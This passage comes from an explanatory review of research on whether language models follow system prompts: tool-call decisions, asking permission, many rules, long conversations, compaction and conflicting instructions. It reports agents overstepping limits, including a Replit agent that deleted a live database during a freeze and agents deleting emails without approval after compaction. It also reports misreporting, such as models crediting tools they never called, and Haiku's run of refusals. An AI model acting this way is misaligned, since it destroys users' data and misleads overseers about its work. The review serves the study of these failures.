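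The models' tool calls usually matched their yes-or-no answers about whether they needed a tool, but those answers were poor guides to whether they actually needed one. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the answers scored between −0.04 and 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need a tool for any of the 817 questions in a factual test and then made no calls, although it couldn't reliably answer 228 of them without a tool.

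In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, thinking before acting also made Qwen3-4B less likely to call tools. Needless calls almost disappeared under all three prompts, but missed calls rose to between 15.7% and 20.2%. Thinking first is meant to improve the decision, but it may mostly make the model call tools less often.

### A signal that behaviour does not follow

The title of the When2Tool paper claims that models already know when to call a tool. The evidence comes from a probe, which is a simple classifier. Sun and colleagues recorded whether the model could answer each task without tools, then trained the probe to predict this from the model's hidden states, the activations inside the network, just before it began to reply.

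The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across the six models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was strong even in the two Llama models, whose tool use had collapsed when they reasoned first. Sun and colleagues used this signal to steer the models' replies, which reduced tool calls and lowered accuracy much less than rewording the prompt did.

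Cheng and colleagues describe a similar mismatch as a gap between knowing and doing. They argue that the need for a tool depends on the model, since a sum that is easy for a large model may be too hard for a small one. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then gave each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions, and kept the system prompt the same. Their counts give these rates of missed calls (among questions that needed a tool) and needless calls (among those that did not).

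| Model | Arithmetic: missed (%) | Arithmetic: needless (%) | Facts: missed (%) | Facts: needless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 45 | 68 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 15 | 60 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 14 | 57 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75 | 31 | 74 | 17 |

Qwen3-8B used the calculator too often and searched too little, so an instruction to use tools less would reduce its unnecessary calculator calls but also make it search even less. The number of missed calls is somewhat inflated, because the strict definition of need includes questions the model fails only once in ten attempts and would usually get right without a tool.

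Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the model's hidden states. When the model chose its first word, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a stronger signal of need did little to make a call more likely. In most of the mistakes they traced, the first probe was right about whether the model needed a tool, but the model did the opposite. The angle was almost the same in a repeat on Llama-3.1-70B, so greater size had not strengthened the link between needing a tool and calling one.

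Saying that the models "know" is still a strong claim, because a probe may detect features of the question that tend to go with difficulty, such as very long numbers or unfamiliar names. Sun and colleagues found a good signal within each level of difficulty, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. But Cheng and colleagues found a much weaker signal on factual questions, whose wording gives few clues to their difficulty.

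A probe may also read a signal that the model doesn't use. When Ke and colleagues altered the neurons their probe relied on most, the effect on tool calls was no clearer than in control tests. It is safer to conclude that the hidden states contain information that could improve the decision to call a tool, and that the instructions tested so far don't get the model to use it well.

### Rules with a visible trigger

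The instruction "only if necessary" requires a model to assess itself, but many rules in a behavioural protocol name a trigger that appears in the message. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested such rules on 19 models in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Within each field, every model received the same system prompt. The finance prompt instructs the model to call a tool whenever the user wants a specific value, such as a price or a bond yield, and to answer conceptual questions directly. It lists typical phrasings of conceptual questions, including "Explain X".

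The benchmark has 750 questions that require a tool and 250 that do not. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Missed calls (%) | Needless calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2 | 77.7 |

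Seventeen of the 19 models made needless tool calls on fewer than 2% of the conceptual questions. That is far better than the results with vaguer instructions, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. "Explain how bond yields work" is also easy to tell apart from a request for today's yield, whereas real messages often combine the two.

Even the best models often missed calls. The scoring also counts refusals and malformed calls as missed, and both judge models count calls to the wrong tool, so some misses were not failures to notice the trigger. Larger models did not consistently do better, as Qwen2.5-32B missed fewer calls than either the 7B or the 72B version.

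The two Llama models apparently made little or no use of the distinction in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of the questions that needed none and made an acceptable call on about 76% of those that needed one. The 8B model made unnecessary calls even more often.

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the same Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on only 19% of the arithmetic problems and missed about three-quarters of the calculator calls it needed. Different definitions of need can't explain such a large difference in how often it called a tool. The prompt, the kind of task and the software that presents the tools must matter a great deal, so a model that overuses tools in one product may underuse them in another.

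Coding agents face a similar decision with "skills", optional instruction files that an agent opens when a short description suggests they are relevant. A description such as "use when editing spreadsheets" gives the agent a condition it can check, whereas "use when helpful" leaves it to guess the value of a file it hasn't read. An agent that skips a file may still write code that runs but ignores the team's conventions, so the mistake is easy to overlook. Tests of whether a prompt gets agents to open these files should therefore record which files the agents read, as well as their finished code.

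### Model size and calls that never happened

Within a model family, larger models may use tools more readily. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OpenVLHarness*, which gives models tools for examining images, searching the web and running code. They analysed about 123,000 attempts at questions from 22 benchmarks.

| Model | Questions answered with no tool call (%) | Calls per question |
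|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 6.2 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.3 | 1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.8 | 2.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 | 1.80 |

In both families, the smallest model left the most questions without a tool call. Some questions need no tool, so an omission isn't always a mistake. GPT-6 Luna, for example, made the fewest calls per question but was more accurate than either Qwen model. There is stronger evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B omitted calls it needed. Another model, Kimi K3, reviewed 9,893 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and identified a missing call as the main cause of 49% of those in visual search and research. Kimi K3's diagnoses agreed with human judgements in 92 of 100 sampled cases.

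Rewriting the instructions helped with some of the failures. Zhou and colleagues had a coding agent revise the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the messages that present tool results. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 4.1 and 3.7 points on two benchmarks where most of the review's recommendations were changes to the text. The score fell slightly on two others, where most of the recommendations were for new tools.

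Some models write as if they had used a tool when they had not. Soni excluded two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, from the main ranking because neither made a single clean call on the questions that required one. Several of their answers still began by crediting a named tool and then gave plausible figures. The sample answer in the finance prompt also begins by crediting a tool, so the models may have copied the required format without calling the tool. Mistral-7B's lack of clean calls may be partly due to the software that extracts tool calls.

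Such an answer is worse than an ordinary missed call because it gives the user a false reason to trust an invented number. It could also pass a test that checks the reply for the tool's name. Similarly, if the memory assistant's prompt told it to begin with "I checked your notes", it might write that sentence before a satay recipe even though it had never opened Priya's page.

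## Can a prompt make a model ask before it acts?

A prompt that spells out which actions need approval can very reliably make a model ask first. Prompting works less well when the model has to notice for itself that a request is unclear. A short instruction to seek clarification may have no effect, and a more forceful one can make the model ask about requests that are already clear.

As with tool calls, a model can fail to ask a question when it should, or ask one when it doesn't need to. Suppose the memory assistant can also send email, and the user writes, "Sort out Friday with Priya." The assistant may need permission ("May I send her this invitation?") or a missing fact ("Is this lunch or dinner?"). A developer can write a permission rule that names the action that triggers it, such as sending an email, but a clarification rule usually has no such visible trigger because the model has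 to work out that something is missing.

### Judging a proposed action

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studied both kinds of question with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario contains a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs that are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleaned up, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or deletes it permanently. The other 60 scenarios include paraphrases, requests with a missing fact, and harmless actions described in alarming words.

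The ten models came from five families: three versions of GPT-5.6, two open GPT-OSS models, two Claude models, two Gemini models and one Qwen model. Each judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios, but they agreed only moderately with one another, so their majority label is a point of comparison rather than a correct answer.

The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where most of the students would have paused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, had the lowest rate and also agreed with the students most often overall (73.4%, against 65.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol). But its rate of acting never changed in the 12 pairs that made a mistake more serious, so its higher agreement doesn't make it the most discerning model.

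Agreement with the students can mean little. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule as a counterexample after seeing the benchmark. The rule mostly looks for risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models responded to between 46% and 71% of the pairs. The largest effect came when the user had not requested the action, which lowered every model's rate of acting by at least 78 percentage points.

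The wording of the question also affected how often models acted. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats, Opus 4.8's rate of acting changed by at most 4.2 percentage points and GPT-OSS-20B's by 52.5. Models that gave the same answer on repeated runs also tended to be more consistent across formats. Opus gave the same answer on all five runs in 93.6% of scenarios, compared with 52.6% for Qwen.

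### What models do when they hold the tools

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks. The model had 15 simulated tools and up to three turns, and could send the user a question instead of calling a tool. The tasks no longer included the proposed action, so the model had to choose what to do.

The table compares the two settings. The first two columns cover the 29 scenarios in which the text determined every detail of the tool call, and the last two cover all 48.

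| Model | Chose to act when judging (%) | Called the proposed tool (%) | Asked permission when judging (%) | Asked permission when acting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.7 | 62.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.8 | 60.0 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.3 | 66.9 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8 | 77.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
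| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.4 | 78.6 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45.5 | 81.4 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.6 | 84.0 | 23.4 | 5.7 |

Every model asked for permission less often when it was acting than when it was judging. The models called the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of cases, and a model's caution in judging did not predict how often it called the tool. Flash-Lite was the least willing to act when judging, but called the tool more often than any other model except Qwen. Many of these calls were appropriate because the user had requested the action, so the figures are not error rates.

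Each model was more likely to call the tool in scenarios it judged safer to act on. A developer could therefore use a model's judgements to find situations in which that model is likely to hesitate, but not to choose the most careful of several models.

The judging prompt defined asking for permission and listed it as one of four options, which may have encouraged the models to choose it. The acting condition didn't mention permission, so the results with tools show the default behaviour that a system prompt has to change. They don't show that the models would ignore an instruction to ask. The two conditions also differed in the hidden action and the reply format, so the experiment can't identify what caused the drop.

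### A written rule about permission

The results were far better with an explicit rule. Pochampally gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 96 cases in which a written policy determined whether the model could act. One policy, for example, lets the assistant move a meeting that only employees attend if its time slot is not protected. The model had all the facts it needed and had to apply the rule, then either call the tool or ask.

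The three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of their scores on cases where they were allowed to act and cases where they had to ask first. None of them attempted an action that needed approval, and their few mistakes were needless questions or malformed replies. All three also made the right choice in all 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks, where the policy requires the customer to confirm any change to an order. This test checked directly for breaches of that rule, which the original benchmark can miss, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged.

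A separate experiment covered all five model families and continued the conversation after the model asked. When the policy required approval, the models acted without it in 2 of 600 cases, both in the GPT-OSS family. When the user refused permission, no model took the action in any of 268 conversations. The models did less well when the user gave permission. In three messaging tasks, the Claude model carried out exactly what the user had approved in 10 of 15 cases and the GPT-OSS model in 6 of 15. In the rest, they asked again.

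These tests are the best evidence that a prompt can make models pause, although they are much simpler than most deployments. The model received the policy with a short task and complete facts, and had one decision to make. A real agent may read its permission rule hours before the rule applies, and may have to recognise that a database command it has just written counts as a "consequential change".

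An agent that breaks the rule on average only once in 300 independent decisions still has about a 49% chance of breaking it at least once in 200. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. An unapproved deletion is more serious than an unapproved calendar change because it may be permanent.

### A short instruction to seek clarification

*A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) used 400 prompts that a model should not simply answer because they were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, responded to each prompt under two system prompts, one of which included an instruction to seek clarification. A rule-based program then sorted the 3,200 replies into nine categories.

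Over-compliance means giving a substantive answer when the model should have asked, refused or deferred. Its rate ranged from 58.0% to 98.8%, and the clarification instruction reduced it only in GPT-4.1-mini. The instruction was minimal, so a more detailed one might have worked better.

In the first analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to ambiguous prompts with a run of refusals that ended the exchange without asking for clarification. No other model did this. Gupta later repeated the tests in three runs, with a fresh session for each prompt, and concluded that the refusals came from running the prompts in sequence within one thread. Earlier exchanges had stayed in the model's context, so one refusal could make the next more likely. Camassa and Shiller's models continued patterns in a similar way.

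Over-compliance was still widespread in the fresh sessions, so that finding doesn't depend on the flaw. The finding that the instruction helped only one model is less certain because it comes from the original runs, where each reply could have influenced later ones.

In 12 DelegationBench scenarios that plainly lacked a necessary fact, the ten models tested chose to request it in all 600 trials. They were judging a proposed action and had "request information" on a list of options. Gupta's models had to ask without such a list, as an assistant in conversation normally does. The list may explain only part of the apparent conflict with Gupta's results, because the models and prompts also differed.

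### A stronger instruction and needless questions

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with contradictory requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also contain at least ten. When asked whether a task contained a conflict, GPT-4o did well, averaging 84.9% on a measure that accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms. When given only the task, it nearly always completed it without mentioning the conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user most often, but in only 45% of cases with one or two conflicts. A more forceful prompt can make models ask the missing questions, but it has drawbacks.

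The researchers then added a prompt that told four models to look for conflicts and ask the user to resolve them. This prompt came before the user's instruction, not in the system prompt. Each model answered 100 instructions with one conflict and 100 with none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, no prompt (%) | Asked about a real conflict, with prompt (%) | Asked when there was no conflict, with prompt (%) |
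|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 96 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 82 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 84 | 22 |

With the prompt, all four models often asked needless questions about conflict-free instructions, which none did without it. Each was still far more likely to ask when a conflict was real, so the prompt did more than make the models ask about everything. Capability had no consistent effect. The smaller GPT model asked more needless questions than the larger one, while Claude 3.5 Haiku asked fewer than Sonnet.

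The prompt would be less useful in most products than it looks in the test, because half of the test's instructions contained a conflict. If only 100 of 1,000 real requests contained one, GPT-4o would, at the rates in the table, ask a question on about 96 of those 100 and about 360 of the other 900. Nearly four-fifths of its questions would then be unnecessary, and users who see that many may start to approve or dismiss questions without reading them.

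A developer can reduce this problem by naming specific conditions instead of giving a general instruction to look for conflicts. An instruction such as "If the user gives two different dates for the same event, ask which is correct" is easier to apply, but it won't cover contradictions the developer didn't foresee.

### An agent that did not stop

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It belonged to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had been testing the agent. According to the agent's replies to Lemkin's questions, it had run unauthorised commands and violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

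The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted, for the reason Breunig gives about apologies from models. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he then recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm that the agent had deleted production data, and called this "unacceptable".

Lemkin's company, SaaStr, counted eleven warnings in capital letters among its instructions to the agent. SaaStr was a Replit customer, so these were presumably messages in the conversation and not part of the system prompt. The account describes more than 100 hours of work with the agent, which is very different from a short test in which the policy accompanies a single task. A failure rate can't be calculated from one incident, because nobody counted how often the agent had obeyed.

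The warnings were also the data's only protection. According to SaaStr, Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze, and the agent was working on the database that held the live records. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code, so that protection would depend less on the agent following instructions.

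## What happens with many rules, long conversations or contradictory requests?

System prompts become less reliable as developers add rules and as conversations grow longer. Weaker models usually fail sooner, but even the strongest rarely follow dozens of rules without a mistake. Contradictory instructions are a different problem, because a model that interprets both instructions correctly still can't follow both. Stating which source takes priority can resolve the conflict when the position of the instructions does not.

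### Why perfect replies become rare

Suppose a system prompt has 50 rules that apply to every reply, and a model follows each rule 98% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, about 64% of replies will break at least one rule (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64).

| Rules that apply | 95% each | 98% each | 99% each | 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 82% | 98% |
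| 50 | 8% | 36% | 60% | 95% |

Only the rules that apply to a reply affect its chance of being perfect. If a behavioural protocol has 50 rules but only five apply to a typical message, a model that follows each rule 98% of the time has a 90% chance of a perfect reply. Over ten such replies, the model has 50 chances to make a mistake, so the probability of a perfect conversation is 36%, the same as for a single reply to which all 50 rules apply.

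Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether models break different rules independently. The study gave 15 models writing tasks with one to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked every rule with code. The rules were in the task prompt, not in a system prompt. Pairs of rules averaged 0.067 on a scale where 0 means the two rules fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. Most of this small link came from rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

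When given eight rules, the models followed 41% of the individual rules but all eight in only 5.7% of replies. If they had a 41% chance of following each rule, independent of the others, they would follow all eight in less than 0.1% of replies, so these figures don't show that models follow each rule independently. The figures combine strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably produced most of the replies that followed all eight.

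The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50% chance of a perfect reply at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 did so at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Size made little difference in the one family that allows a direct comparison, as Llama 3.1 fell below 50% at two rules with either 70 billion or 405 billion parameters. But the rules were fairly hard, since the models followed even a single rule only 70.7% of the time on average.

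### From 10 to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked each of five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules. The same rules appeared in the system prompt for half of the trials and in the user's message for the other half. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of replies that followed every rule, with each figure based on 160 replies.

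| Model | 10 rules (%) | 20 rules (%) | 40 rules (%) | 80 rules (%) | 160 rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Eliav says the rate of perfect replies is zero for every model by 80 rules, although the table includes four at that point, three from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B. The stronger Claude model did better than the weaker one at 10, 20 and 40 rules, but neither wrote a perfect essay with 80.

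Compounding explains only part of the decline. If Sonnet's mistakes were independent, its 93.8% success with ten rules would imply that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have followed every rule in 77% of its replies to the 40-rule prompts, but it did so in only 23.8%, which implies about 96.5% per rule. Sonnet therefore followed each rule less reliably as the number of rules grew. This may be partly because a short essay has limited room for required words.

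Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet. Whether the rules were formatted as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table usually made little difference, except for Gemini. With 40 rules, Gemini followed 18.1 percentage points fewer of them when they were in prose instead of plain lines. Many of the affected replies contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules, instead of an essay.

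### How the same model can handle thousands of rules, or seven

Other results look far more encouraging. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given keywords, each counting as one instruction. The score is the share of keywords included, not the share of perfect reports. The best of 20 models scored 68% with 500 keywords, and models' scores fell in three different patterns as the number of keywords rose.

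| Decline | Examples | Pattern as keywords increased |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | Nearly perfect up to 150 or more, then a steeper fall |
| Steady | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A roughly straight decline |
| Early | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout | A rapid fall, levelling off at about 7–15% |

The weaker models mostly left a required word out altogether, whereas reasoning models such as o3 more often used a close variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Variation between runs fitted the earlier account, in which behaviour is least predictable in the middle of the range. The weakest models became more consistent almost at once because they failed every time, mid-ranking models varied most at 150 to 300 keywords, and the best models kept becoming less predictable up to 500. Most models were also more likely to include keywords near the start of the list, especially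 with around 150 to 200 keywords.

These results are now out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 keywords, so Arize extended the list to thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss keywords at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Beyond their limits, models also failed in other ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish the report, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its whole output allowance on reasoning.

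The same model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven rules in Vasileva's test. Scoring is one reason for the difference, because a report with 99% of 5,000 keywords still lacks 50 and would fail a test that requires every rule. The kind of rule also matters. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the older GPT-4o followed a single instruction to include keywords 98% of the time, but a single instruction about the number of sentences only 73%. A model can put a missing keyword almost anywhere, while a sentence count depends on the whole text. Vasileva found that each added rule reduced compliance with structure rules about twice as much as compliance with vocabulary rules.

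Developers therefore can't use any of these tests to determine a safe number of rules. The rules tested also don't closely resemble a behavioural protocol, because nearly all of them apply to every reply. In the closest test, Mu and colleagues added between one and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a real text-adventure game. Each rule required the model to output specific text under a certain condition, and the researchers sent messages that met those conditions.

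All five models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their scores fell close to zero as the number of rules approached 20. This happened even though the test had no conflicting instructions, tools or long conversations. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the IFScale results suggest that current ones would do better. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged only 5.1 checkable rules, so the prompts in many products may have too few rules to cause this failure.

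### Five turns and fifty turns

A system prompt stays at the start of a conversation while the text after it grows. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep following it, using 500 system prompts based on real ones, each followed by five user messages. Another model judged whether each reply met the two or three rules relevant to that message. The table covers the 356 conversations in which later messages depended on earlier ones. The last column is a calculation of how many conversations would have every reply meet its rules if all five turns were independent and as hard as the first.

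| Model | Perfect after one turn (%) | Perfect after five turns (%) | Expected after five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 33.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.3 | 28.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 78.9 | 12.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.5 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

In both the Qwen and the Llama family, the smaller model was worse on the first turn and much worse after five. Llama 3.1 70B declined about as much as expected if errors simply compounded across turns, but the others declined more. Qin and colleagues suggest that the first message in these conversations was often simpler than the later ones.

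Earlier mistakes also contributed. When the researchers replaced a model's previous replies with correct ones, its later replies generally followed the system prompt better, especially in conversations where the messages depended on one another. This fits Camassa and Shiller's finding that models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier replies. A model that breaks rules more often at the start has more bad examples to copy, which may be one reason weaker models deteriorate so badly.

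These models are all from 2024 or earlier. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests newer ones over 50 turns, with rules that appear to be introduced during the conversation instead of in a system prompt. In its hardest setting, most models followed fewer than 60% of the rules by turn 50. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout, though they declined by 9% and 13%. Flash Lite is a lightweight model, so the ability to follow rules in long conversations does not simply increase with general capability. Every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns, so the failures were not just due to rules being far back in the conversation.

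A model may state a rule correctly and then break it in its next reply, so *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measures recall and compliance separately. A developer who checks a long conversation by asking the assistant to repeat its instructions tests only recall.

### How a summary can delete a rule

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, many harnesses use a process called compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the older messages. The summary usually preserves the goal and the progress made, because the agent needs them to continue. But it can omit a rule about how to do the work, with no visible effect until the rule applies.

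When a long conversation is compacted into a summary, an instruction can be lost. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an email agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The user told it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions only to 13, perhaps because the summary had already described the task as deleting emails.

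The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. In most of the other 75, the agent still deleted nothing, so a test that checked only for unauthorised deletions would have missed most of the sessions where the instruction was lost.

In wider tests with other user instructions, the summaries and other compression methods kept an average of 17% of the instructions, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries alone kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Some models kept about 90% when they summarised agent sessions of 10,000 tokens, but far fewer at 100,000. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar bias in real coding sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

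System prompts have an advantage when a long conversation is compacted, because many harnesses keep them word for word instead of summarising them. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) placed the same company policies in different parts of the context, compacted it and then requested something the policy forbade, such as emailing a document to someone outside the company. Compaction caused no additional violations when the policy was in the system prompt. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the policy was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The protection comes from the harness rather than from the model giving system prompts priority, so it would disappear if the harness summarised the system prompt too.

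When a policy is outside the system message, the model that summarises the conversation can matter more than the model that acts on the summary. Chen tested seven models, and none broke a policy while it was fully in view. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, they broke policies in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. But GLM-5.1's rate rose from 7% with its own summary to 53% with DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek's fell from 93% with its own summary to 13% with GLM's. Each pairing had only 15 cases, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which makes them more likely to omit the policy. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that switching to a cheaper summarising model could change an agent's behaviour even if the system prompt and main model stay the same.

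Rules specific to one organisation were most at risk. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models often refuse to violate those norms even without an instruction. The memory assistant's rule about checking its notes should survive compaction if the harness preserves the system prompt. But if the user writes "don't email Priya until I've seen the draft" early in a long conversation, compaction could remove that instruction because it isn't in the system prompt.

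### When instructions contradict each other

Developers generally expect models to follow the system prompt when a user requests something it forbids. *Control Illusion*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, reports that models often don't. When the system and user messages gave conflicting instructions, the six models tested did not reliably follow the system message, even when the conflict was about simple formatting.

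SysBench gives some idea of how conflicting requests affect models of different capability. About a fifth of its user messages conflict with the system prompt. GPT-4 Turbo followed all the relevant rules about 76.5% of the time, with or without a conflict. When there was a conflict, Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 60.7% to 59.0%, and the 8B version from 48.2% to 42.3%. Both Qwen2 models fell by more than ten points, the larger from 67.4% to 52.6% and the smaller from 29.3% to 18.6%. GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models, did better with a conflict. The conflicting messages were different from the others, so their content may account for part of each gap. How a company trains its models seems to matter at least as much as their size.

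Some contradictions are within the developer's own instructions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) examined the instruction files that software projects provide for coding agents and confirmed 16 cases of conflicting instructions. One file contained an instruction to put new components in one directory and, a few lines later, an instruction to create them in another. No agent can follow both, and a more capable one can at best notice the conflict and ask which instruction to follow.

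An instruction can also contradict the facts, as when a team switches its code to a new convention but forgets to update the instruction file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with this problem. In one, the instruction was to report messages with Python's print function, but all the existing code used Python's logging system. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running on GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. The request described only what the feature should do.

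The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code mostly followed the file even though it pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever it conflicts with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, neither agent rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

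| Agent | Followed the code, without the sentence (%) | Followed the code, with the sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.5 | 94.4 |
| Codex CLI | 0.8 | 88.3 |

Their explanation is that the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn in training to give lower priority. The added sentence makes following the code an instruction too. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that agents follow the most specific instruction they have about the conflict.

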